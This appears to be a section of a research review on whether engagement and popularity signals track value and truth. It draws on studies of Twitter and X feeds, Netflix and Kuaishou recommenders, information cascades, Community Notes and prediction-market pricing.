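*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which a reverse-chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

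The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers varied in the chronological feed. A positive number means the engagement-ranked feed had more of the quality.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (out-group animosity) | +0.24 SD |
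| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so on politics at least, the feed that increased time spent chose tweets that users said they liked less.

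The comparison with a chronological feed helps separate the effect of ranking from people's choice to follow angry accounts, because both feeds reflected the same choices about whom to follow. But the audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, including many they would normally scroll past.

The team then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already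 agree with.

This drawback may be avoidable. The pool had only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking, and may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced the amount of hostile content and avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why engagement and stated preference differ. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). In Fast Company Middle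 East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers suggest that this happens because the ranking gives replies a lot of weight and people reply more often to posts they disagree with.

Some of the same researchers are testing feeds that users control directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found in two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, that users could weight their own values to get feeds that reflected them. These feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones, but they also risk echoing the user's tastes.

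What a feed shows people may influence what they say they want. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports on a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans. Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching from that feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Over time, rankings also influence whom people follow, so even a chronological feed reflects preferences that ranking has influenced.

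### When engagement and value rise together

The case for engagement is stronger at Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million subscribers among about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used a decade ago, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Most of the increase in engagement from recommendations came from matching titles to the right people, and much less came from simply displaying them.

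People who watch more because the service found them a better film probably benefit. But the researchers, most of whom worked at Netflix, decline to make precise claims about value to users, because the benefit would depend on why people watched more.

A later experiment has more direct evidence. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, split 8.5 million subscribers into two groups for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. With the improvements:

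- viewing hours rose by 0.37%
- the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%
- the number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%
- the number of titles they gave a thumbs-up rose by 0.57%.

The average title was about as good a match as before, and slightly worse on two of the measures, probably because people found more titles they liked but also tried some marginal ones they would otherwise have skipped. A thumbs-up is closer to a considered opinion than viewing time is, so the rise in thumbs-ups counts against the view that the extra viewing was all impulse. It doesn't show whether people thought the extra viewing was time well spent.

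Short videos are a harder test, because the next one starts with almost no decision by the viewer. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of it. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers just added these answers to the training data, they would have little effect because clicks and watch times are far more numerous.

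Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, addressed this problem by training a separate part of the model on the questionnaire answers to predict which of two videos a user would find more satisfying. An extra term in the training objective pushes the main ranking to agree with those predictions. In a seven-day test in two areas of the platform, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%.

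So a platform can sometimes improve satisfaction without giving up engagement, presumably because its existing ranking had missed videos that people would both enjoy and watch. But a week is too short to show whether users later regretted the extra time. The few people who answer may also differ from the rest, and they report how they feel about one video while it is playing rather than how they judge the hour they spent.

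These results fit the Kleinberg model, in which engagement and value rise together when a change helps people find things they would choose on reflection, but not when it mainly makes stopping harder. People usually deliberate more when choosing a film for the evening than when scrolling, and a subscription gives them a regular reason to ask whether the service is worth having. Netflix is therefore a favourable case for using engagement as a proxy for value, and its results may not carry over to a free feed where each post takes a few seconds.

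Platforms can check several signals together to judge whether longer sessions reflect a real improvement. They probably do if satisfaction ratings and return visits don't fall. A rise in "not interested" clicks is a warning that they may not. Similar questions arise for chatbots tuned for engagement.

### How true and false news spread

The best-known evidence on truth and engagement comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), who studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. Each cascade in the study carried a story that fact-checking organisations had investigated.

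Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Removing automated accounts did not change the pattern. Novelty may partly explain it, since the false stories differed more from what users had recently seen and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust.

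Twitter showed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so ranking can't explain most of this difference. It seems to come mainly from what people chose to share.

The study also found that false stories spread in a different shape, with longer chains of retweets. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that the differences in shape almost vanished when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. The differences had mostly come from size, since bigger cascades tend to have longer chains. False news appears to spread by the same process as true news but to be more infectious.

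A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in reach. If each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average, a cascade has an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 shares. At 0.9, the expected total is 10. The reanalysis therefore does not overturn the main result that false stories spread further, but it makes it less likely that a platform could detect false news from the shape of its spread.

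Retweets were biased towards false stories, at least among those that fact-checkers examined. A learning system that ranks posts by how likely they are to be retweeted would then show false stories to still more people. Displaying popularity can add to the effect by encouraging people to copy one another.

### Do rankings favour unreliable sources?

Li and Gao studied 40 million tweets about the 2024 US presidential election. They classified tweets by whether they linked to websites on lists of unreliable or mainstream news sources, which they could do for only about 2% of the tweets. On average, a tweet linking to an unreliable source received about a third as many views as one linking to a mainstream source. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feed's ranking from the effect of accounts' follower counts.

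The ranking could still have given unreliable sources more views than a different formula would have. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for unreliable sources and 46% for mainstream ones. In a weighted sum, enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao regard likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They therefore argue that the sum lets quick reactions substitute for thoughtful ones.

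Researchers rebuilt the 2023 tweet ranking in a simulation and tried other formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce exposure to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A gate worked better. It sharply lowers a tweet's score unless the system predicts enough replies and quotes, and it shifted exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing total engagement. The simulation assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but writers who learned about the gate could start writing tweets to attract replies.

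It is also doubtful that a reply shows thought. Epstein and colleagues' work suggests that many replies come from people who object to a post. If both findings hold, a formula that relies more on replies would show users fewer unreliable sources but more posts that clash with their values, and X's cut in the reply weight could have the opposite effects. No single weight on replies could serve both truth and value, because a reply would then be evidence that a post is true but also that users don't value it.

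Platforms can instead use information from outside the engagement log. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, has lowered the ranking of misleading content, added fact-checking labels and banned some material. According to the paper, research finds that untrustworthy content is far from prevalent on social media, but even a small share can matter on platforms this large. For example, if a platform has a billion daily views of news, 1% is ten million views a day.

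## When does popularity pick out the better item?

Ranking items by clicks, likes or sales is in effect a vote. An old theorem shows how well voting can work and what conditions the voters must meet.

### Independent votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each person is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

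By the same arithmetic, a majority is right less often than its members when each of them is usually wrong. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. This happens when readers judge a cold remedy that most of them wrongly believe in.

Even people who never communicate may also fail to be independent, because they can make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence is sound and each person is right 65% of the time, while in the fifth it is misleading and each is right 40% of the time. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only about 80% of the time. A larger crowd would do no better, because it would get nearly all the misleading cases wrong.

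### Information cascades

People online can often see what others chose before making their own choice. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can leave most of a crowd's knowledge unused, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new gadget, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint about its quality that is right 60% of the time in this example. They can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

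1. The first person follows their own hint, so everyone else can work out what it was.
2. If the second person's hint agrees with the first person's choice, they do the same. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and the coin decides.
3. If the first two both bought the gadget, the third person buys it too, even with an unfavourable hint. Two purchases in a row have a 48% chance if the gadget is good and a 28% chance if it is bad. An unfavourable hint has a 40% chance if it is good and a 60% chance if it is bad. Multiplying these gives 0.192 against 0.168, so the gadget is still more likely to be good.
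4. The fourth person knows that the third would have bought it whatever their hint, so the third purchase adds no information. The fourth person therefore faces the same evidence as the third and also buys, and so does everyone after them.

This is an information cascade. Two refusals start one in the other direction, and if the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. Cascades start quickly:

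| People so far | In a correct cascade | No cascade yet | In a wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 5.8% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 0.1% | 36.8% |

The crowd ends up right about 63% of the time, barely better than one person deciding alone and far worse than 101 independent voters. Adding more people doesn't help. A log of a million purchases might contain no more information than the first two, but a learning system that treated the purchases as independent would count them as overwhelming evidence. Even when the hints are right 80% of the time, the crowd is right only about 86% of the time.

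A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little new evidence, such as a published test of the gadget or the choice of someone who clearly knows more, can reverse it. People would also eventually correct mistakes if they could see earlier hints, since enough contrary hints would outweigh the first few. Unlike a sales count, a review that explains what its writer found reveals some of these hints.

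### Songs, comments and science stories

Real people differ in taste and don't follow the crowd so strictly. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), known as the Music Lab study, measured how much others' choices matter. On the study's website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others, split at random among eight "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero.

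The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts, where people couldn't see anyone else's choice. It therefore tested whether popularity tracks a crowd's taste and had no bearing on truth.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song could succeed in one world and fail in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another in a column with the most downloaded at the top. The column made success more unequal and less predictable.

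In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then inverted the songs' popularity counts, so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and showed the false counts to new listeners in an experiment with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not become real for the market as a whole.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller manipulation on a real news site where readers vote on comments. In a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments, they randomly gave some a favourable start and others an unfavourable one. A favourable start made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to MIT News. An unfavourable start had no lasting effect on average. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that some readers joined in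 the criticism while others voted the comment up to correct it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Favourable votes attracted more favourable votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news, and the researchers could not say why. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that readers might have corrected unfair criticism because the mood on that site was generally positive. Readers of other sites may not do the same.

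In the Music Lab's column, the popular songs had both a larger number beside them and a better place on the page, so position bias could explain part of the result. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the effect of the number from the effect of position. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend the most interesting of 100 science stories. Only some participants saw each story's vote count, and the order of the stories varied. Hogg and Lerman used the votes of participants who saw a random order and no counts to estimate how appealing each story was and how much attention each position received.

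They then compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter on each factor. The most appealing stories drew about three times as many votes as the least appealing, and stories in the best positions drew about four times as many as those in the worst. Stories with the highest displayed counts drew about twice as many votes as those with the lowest, after allowing for appeal and position.

The counts also changed how people judged what they read. Participants who opened a story voted for it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. With counts, they also spent about 20% less time on the task. The final votes still matched the stories' appeal about as well with counts as without. When the story with the latest vote moved to the top, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When the order was fixed, it was 0.45 without and 0.34 with.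 The order clearly mattered more than the counts, which made no statistically significant difference to the correlation in either case. But with only about 200 people in each run, the experiment could have missed moderate harm from the counts.

### How much weight should popularity have?

Nobody can examine every song or story, so ignoring what others have found would be wasteful. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) used a simple model to work out how much weight popularity should have.

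Each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and users pick one item at a time. With probability β, a user picks by popularity, and the item at popularity rank r is chosen with probability proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α concentrates these picks on the most popular items. Otherwise, the user picks an item with probability proportional to its quality.

If everyone picks by quality (β = 0), the average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67, because mediocre items still get a fair share of picks. If everyone picks by popularity (β = 1), the average is 0.5, the same as choosing at random, because nothing connects the ranking to quality. A mixture can beat both. To see why, suppose there are 100 items and the popularity ranking happens to match their quality perfectly. Picks by popularity would then have these results:

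| α | Share of picks going to the top item | Average quality of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.97 |

Following an accurate ranking closely is much better than relying on one's own imperfect judgment, but the ranking has to become accurate first. When α is 2, an item that takes an early lead by luck gets most of the picks by popularity and can keep its lead whatever its quality. When α is 1, those picks are spread widely enough for the picks by quality to correct the order. In simulations of a million picks, average quality was highest at α = 1 with β at about 0.4. If people stick more closely to the top of the ranking than they do at α = 1, the best weight on popularity is lower. If they hardly attend to rank, picking by popularity is close to picking at random, and any weight on it lowers average quality.

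Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) reached different conclusions in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* by assuming different user behaviour. In their model, each user inspects a few items and always identifies the best of them. If the items are drawn at random, inspecting two is enough for popularity to match quality in the long run, but the typical pick is then better than only about two-thirds of the items. With a mild bias towards popular items (α up to 1), users may have to inspect very many items before this match is certain. With a stronger bias, inspecting a few is again enough, but the best item comes to dominate the market.

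So a strong focus on top-ranked items is harmful in one model and can be harmless in the other. Nematzadeh and colleagues measured the quality of what fallible users pick as the ranking develops, while Gaeta and colleagues looked at where a market settles after unlimited time, with users who never misjudge what they inspect. A real platform should not copy a figure like 0.4 from either model. But both models depend on users who judge for themselves. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, if too many people just buy the bestseller, the ranking can stay wrong however carefully everyone else chooses.

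### Evidence from Reddit and Hacker News

Popularity on real sites can be a better guide to quality than the Music Lab might suggest. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied Reddit and Hacker News, where users submit and vote on links, which the sites rank by votes and age. Stoddard collected votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks, then estimated how well each article would have done if equal numbers of people had seen each one without knowing its score. The method resembles the position-based click model but also accounts for age and displayed score. It accurately recovered the relative quality of the songs in the Music Lab data.

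The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 in five sections of Reddit, compared with 0.57 for the Music Lab songs. Mediocre articles were rarely among the most popular.

Luck still mattered a great deal. Stoddard compared Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission. Whether an article entered on the first or second page depended on which other articles were competing at that moment. Those that entered on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that entered on the second.

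The correlations also leave out articles that hardly anyone saw. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. On Reddit, according to earlier research that Stoddard cites, users had already submitted over half of the popular images at least once without success. Other images like these were presumably never resubmitted. High popularity on these sites is therefore fairly good evidence that an item appeals to their users, but low popularity is weak evidence that it doesn't.

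### Bought popularity

Sellers and political campaigners can also inflate popularity by posting fake reviews, running bots (automated accounts that pose as people), or paying for campaigns that imitate grassroots support. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and the damage depends on how much real people rely on the counts.

If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the right option leads by about 20 votes on average, so it would take about 20 fake votes to cancel the lead. In the cascade model, two fake purchases at the start would make everyone else buy, provided nobody suspected them. The experiments suggest that real sites fall between these two cases. A favourable start raised comment ratings by a quarter, which is far from total conformity, but most of the songs that the Music Lab falsely presented as hits did become hits.

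Fake votes therefore do the most damage early on, and deleting them later may not undo it, because by then real people have added sincere votes that they would not otherwise have cast. A platform that finds a fake campaign would also have to discount some of the sincere votes that followed it, and it can't easily tell which ones.

### Random exposure and hidden counts

Since early luck causes much of the trouble, one remedy is to show every new item to some randomly chosen users before ranking it. This can take up only a small share of the ranking. Hacker News had about 3.25 million page views in December 2014, and each page of its ranking lists 30 articles. If half of those views were of the ranking, showing each of 5,000 new articles 200 times over two weeks would use about 5% of the article positions shown in that time.

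If 5% of viewers vote for an article, 200 views give a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar articles, but precise enough to identify an overlooked article that 15% of viewers would vote for. Collecting these views means that some people see more weak articles, as they do when a search engine shuffles its results.

Hiding the counts makes votes more independent. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, it also made people take more time and did not significantly improve the outcome, so it seems most worthwhile while an item is new and its count is mostly luck. The ranking still influences people, and in the experiment its influence was stronger than that of the counts.

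Neither remedy helps when voters share a bias.

### Agreement between people who usually differ

When two groups have opposite biases, a platform can offset them by looking for items that both groups approve of. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested a version of this idea on news websites. They used the browsing records and stated political leanings of 6,890 Americans, along with reliability scores from NewsGuard, whose trained journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100.

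The number of people who visited a site had almost no correlation with its reliability (0.03). The political diversity of its visitors was more informative. Among sites with the same average leaning, the correlation between diversity and reliability was 0.38, and allowing for popularity made little difference. The link was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican audiences than for those with mostly Democratic ones, where it was weak and nearly vanished when frequent visitors were given more weight.

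Bhadani and colleagues then added audience diversity to a standard recommender, which suggests sites that similar users visit. The standard version recommended less reliable sites than people actually visited, while the modified version recommended more reliable ones and predicted people's visits only slightly less well. A correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the differences in reliability unexplained, and it describes whole websites, so it can't show whether a particular article is true. It also comes from a time when publishers had no reason to seek a mixed audience. They expect diversity to be harder to fake than popularity, provided platforms can detect accounts that pretend to hold political views.

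### Community Notes

X applies the same principle to individual claims. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X publishes the notes that people with different views find helpful. Meta adopted the algorithm in 2025. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes its central formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

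Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The program estimates all of these from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. To be published, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

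Suppose raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for all of them. Everyone on one side gives note A a 1 and everyone on the other gives it a 0, while both sides give note B an average of 0.85. If 90% of the raters are on A's side, A has the higher average, at 0.90. But the formula attributes most of A's support to viewpoint:

| | Average rating | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
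| Note A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 0.85 | 0 | 0.45 |

Only B clears the threshold. In practice B would also need many ratings, 72 by Laprevotte's formula, because the program pulls iₙ towards zero when ratings are few, as if each note began with about nine neutral ratings. This protects against luck and small groups of allies, but it also means notes take longer to clear the threshold.

The published notes seem good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. But X publishes only about 9% of notes, often late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post received its first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that roughly 80% of a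 post's engagement has typically happened by the time notes appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health claims never got enough ratings for a verdict.

The shortage of raters is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that people submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. AI programs have been allowed to write notes since July 2025 and can produce them much faster than people can rate them.

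Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every central check except the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would have reached it with enough further ratings like those they already had. The proposed rule would publish a note once its support is at least as strong and broad as that of several notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger. When replayed on 857,256 past notes, the rule published about 36,000 that X had not. Raters drawn from the general population found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. But the rule missed about a quarter of the notes X did publish, and it published the notes they shared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. A replay can't show how people would have rated notes that appeared earlier.

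That matters because publication changes the ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that the number of ratings jumped on publication by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Early raters may therefore be a poor sample of the people who see a note once it is public. The system is also open to manipulation. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work in which accounts faked agreement across the political divide to get notes published.

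Even with enough honest raters, the method cannot correct a bias that both sides share. A true note that one side resents may never appear, so the method can fail on the most divisive claims, where a correction might matter most. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, points out that the method also doesn't address what nobody writes about.

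## How do market prices gather information, and how accurate are they?

A market price gives more weight to people who are confident enough to risk a loss, whereas a count of clicks or votes weights everyone equally. Suppose nine people have a vague feeling that tonight's football match will go ahead, and a tenth is standing on the flooded pitch. The tenth would lose a vote nine to one. If all ten could bet instead, the tenth would stake a lot and most of the others little or nothing, because a wrong bet, unlike a wrong vote, costs money.

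Giving larger bets more influence on the price only helps if more confident bettors tend to know more. Bet size depends on wealth as well as confidence, and some rich people are confidently wrong. But people who are often wrong lose money, and with it some of their influence on later prices. In contrast, someone who keeps clicking on bad search results has as much influence on the ranking as before.

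### Scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy needs exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. No central planner could use all this knowledge, because it changes daily and turning it into statistics removes the details that matter.

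Prices can pass on the information that other people need. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Firms that buy tin then use less of it or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive too. Almost nobody involved has to know what happened.

Hayek claimed only that prices lead people to "move in the right direction", not that prices are perfect. People can act on a price without knowing what caused it, but this is also a drawback. A firm that sees only the price of tin can't tell whether a mine has closed or traders believe a false rumour that it has.

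### How private information gets into a price

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much of one person's knowledge reaches a price. The model has three kinds of traders:

- An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons that have nothing to do with the share's worth.
- Market makers are dealers who fill everyone's orders. They see only the total and set the price at what the share is worth on average, given that total.

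In the simplest version, they trade once. For example, the market makers might expect a share to be worth £100, with a standard deviation of £10. The noise traders' orders add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider knows that the share is worth £110.

When total orders come to 1,000 shares bought, the market makers can't tell who bought them. Kyle's solution sets the price by a simple rule:

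price = £100 + λ × (insider's order + noise traders' orders)

λ = (standard deviation of worth) / (2 × standard deviation of noise orders) = 10/2,000 = £0.005

So each extra share bought raises the price by half a penny. The insider knows this and has to decide how much to buy:

| Shares the insider buys | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | £102.50 | £3,750 |
| 1,000 | £105 | £5,000 |
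| 1,500 | £107.50 | £3,750 |
| 2,000 | £110 | £0 |

The insider's best order is 1,000 shares, which on average moves the price halfway to the share's true value. If the insider knew that the share was worth £90, they would do best to sell 1,000 shares, and the price would fall to £95 on average.

In any one round, the noise traders can push the price well away from these averages. Kyle therefore measures price informativeness, or how much of traders' private information the price reveals, by how uncertain the share's worth remains after trading. The variance of that worth falls from 100 to 50, so the price reveals half the private information. The standard deviation falls from £10 to about £7.

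The price stays just as informative when there is more noise trading. If the noise traders' orders double in size, they hide the insider better, so the insider also trades twice as much. The price still reflects half of the insider's information, and the insider's profit doubles. This result depends on the insider being indifferent to risk. Over many rounds of trading, the insider trades gradually, and by the end the price reflects all of the insider's information.

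One informed person can therefore move a price substantially, however many uninformed traders there are, although the same person would have almost no effect on a majority vote. But Kyle assumes that the noise traders' orders are independent of the share's value and that the market makers know how large those orders tend to be. If many uninformed people buy because of the same false rumour, the market makers may mistake their orders for an insider's.

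Some evidence suggests that real markets also depend on a few informed traders. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders on Polymarket, a large betting exchange, produced its accuracy, while the majority funded it through their losses.

### Why a price can't reveal everything

On average, the noise traders in Kyle's model lose what the insider gains, £5,000 in the example. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 why a market with costly information needs someone to lose money in this way.

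If a market price revealed everything researchers had found, anyone could learn it from the price for free. Nobody would then pay for research, so the price would no longer reflect any, and research would become profitable again. A price therefore can't stay fully revealing when information costs money. The market settles where prices reveal only part of what researchers know, and trading on the rest earns them just enough to cover the cost of their research.

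In the example, research would lose money if it cost £6,000 to find out what the share is worth. It would be profitable only if the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation above 1,200 shares. In a market too small for that, the price would stay around £100 whatever the share was really worth.

Accuracy therefore depends partly on whether a question attracts people who bet for other reasons. According to Asterisk (2026), roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, goes on sport, and most bets on these exchanges are not on questions that might produce useful information. Researching a question that matters a lot to the public but interests few gamblers may not be profitable.

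### Reading a price as a probability

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. On Kalshi and Polymarket that sum is $1, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying at that price, and someone who thinks it is 60% expects to gain the same amount by betting against the event. The price settles where the amounts people want to buy and sell are equal, which may differ from the average opinion.

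Charles Manski showed in 2006 how far a market's price can be from its traders' average belief. In his model, all traders have the same budget, are indifferent to risk and stake everything on the side they favour. At price p, a dollar buys 1/p contracts on the event or 1/(1 − p) contracts against it. The number of contracts on each side must match, which happens only when the share of traders betting on the event is p. The price therefore shows the share of traders who think the chance is above p, but not how far above p they think it is.

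At 50 cents, half the traders think the chance is above 50% and half think it is below. The two extreme cases are:

- The buyers think it is barely above 50% and the others are sure the event won't happen. The mean belief is about ½ × 50% + ½ × 0% = 25%.
- The buyers are sure it will happen and the others think the chance is barely below 50%. The mean belief is about ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

In general, a price of p shows only that the mean belief lies between p² and 2p − p². The range is widest at 50 cents and narrows as the price approaches zero or one dollar. At 90 cents, it runs from 81% to 99%.

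Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that people rarely stake everything they have. Cautious traders bet more when the price is further from what they believe. Under a standard model of caution (logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth is equally welcome), a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q will buy this many contracts:

w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

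A negative number of contracts means betting against the event. Purchases and sales cancel out when the price, p, equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was usually close to the mean belief under other plausible assumptions.

Suppose a market has two traders, Ann and Ben, with $100 each. Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance and Ben thinks 40%, so their mean belief is 60%. Under Manski's assumptions, both stake everything and the price is 50 cents. Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumptions, Ann stakes $50, Ben stakes $33 and the price is 60 cents. If the event then happens, Ann ends up with $133 and Ben with $67, so Ann has twice Ben's influence on the next price. That is useful if Ann is the better judge, but one win could easily be luck.

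Manski's bound shows that the price alone can't identify traders' mean belief, but the extreme cases require traders to behave oddly. The mean belief may also be wrong. Most people who look up a price want to know whether events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Checking this property, called calibration, requires data on outcomes.

### A million forecasts

Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University tested this in a study published in *PNAS* in 2026, after an earlier version called *The knowability of the future*. The study covers 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years, from hours to years ahead, in twelve areas such as elections, technology and security. The forecasts came from Polymarket; Kalshi; Manifold, where people bet with play money; and Metaculus, where they submit probabilities without trading.

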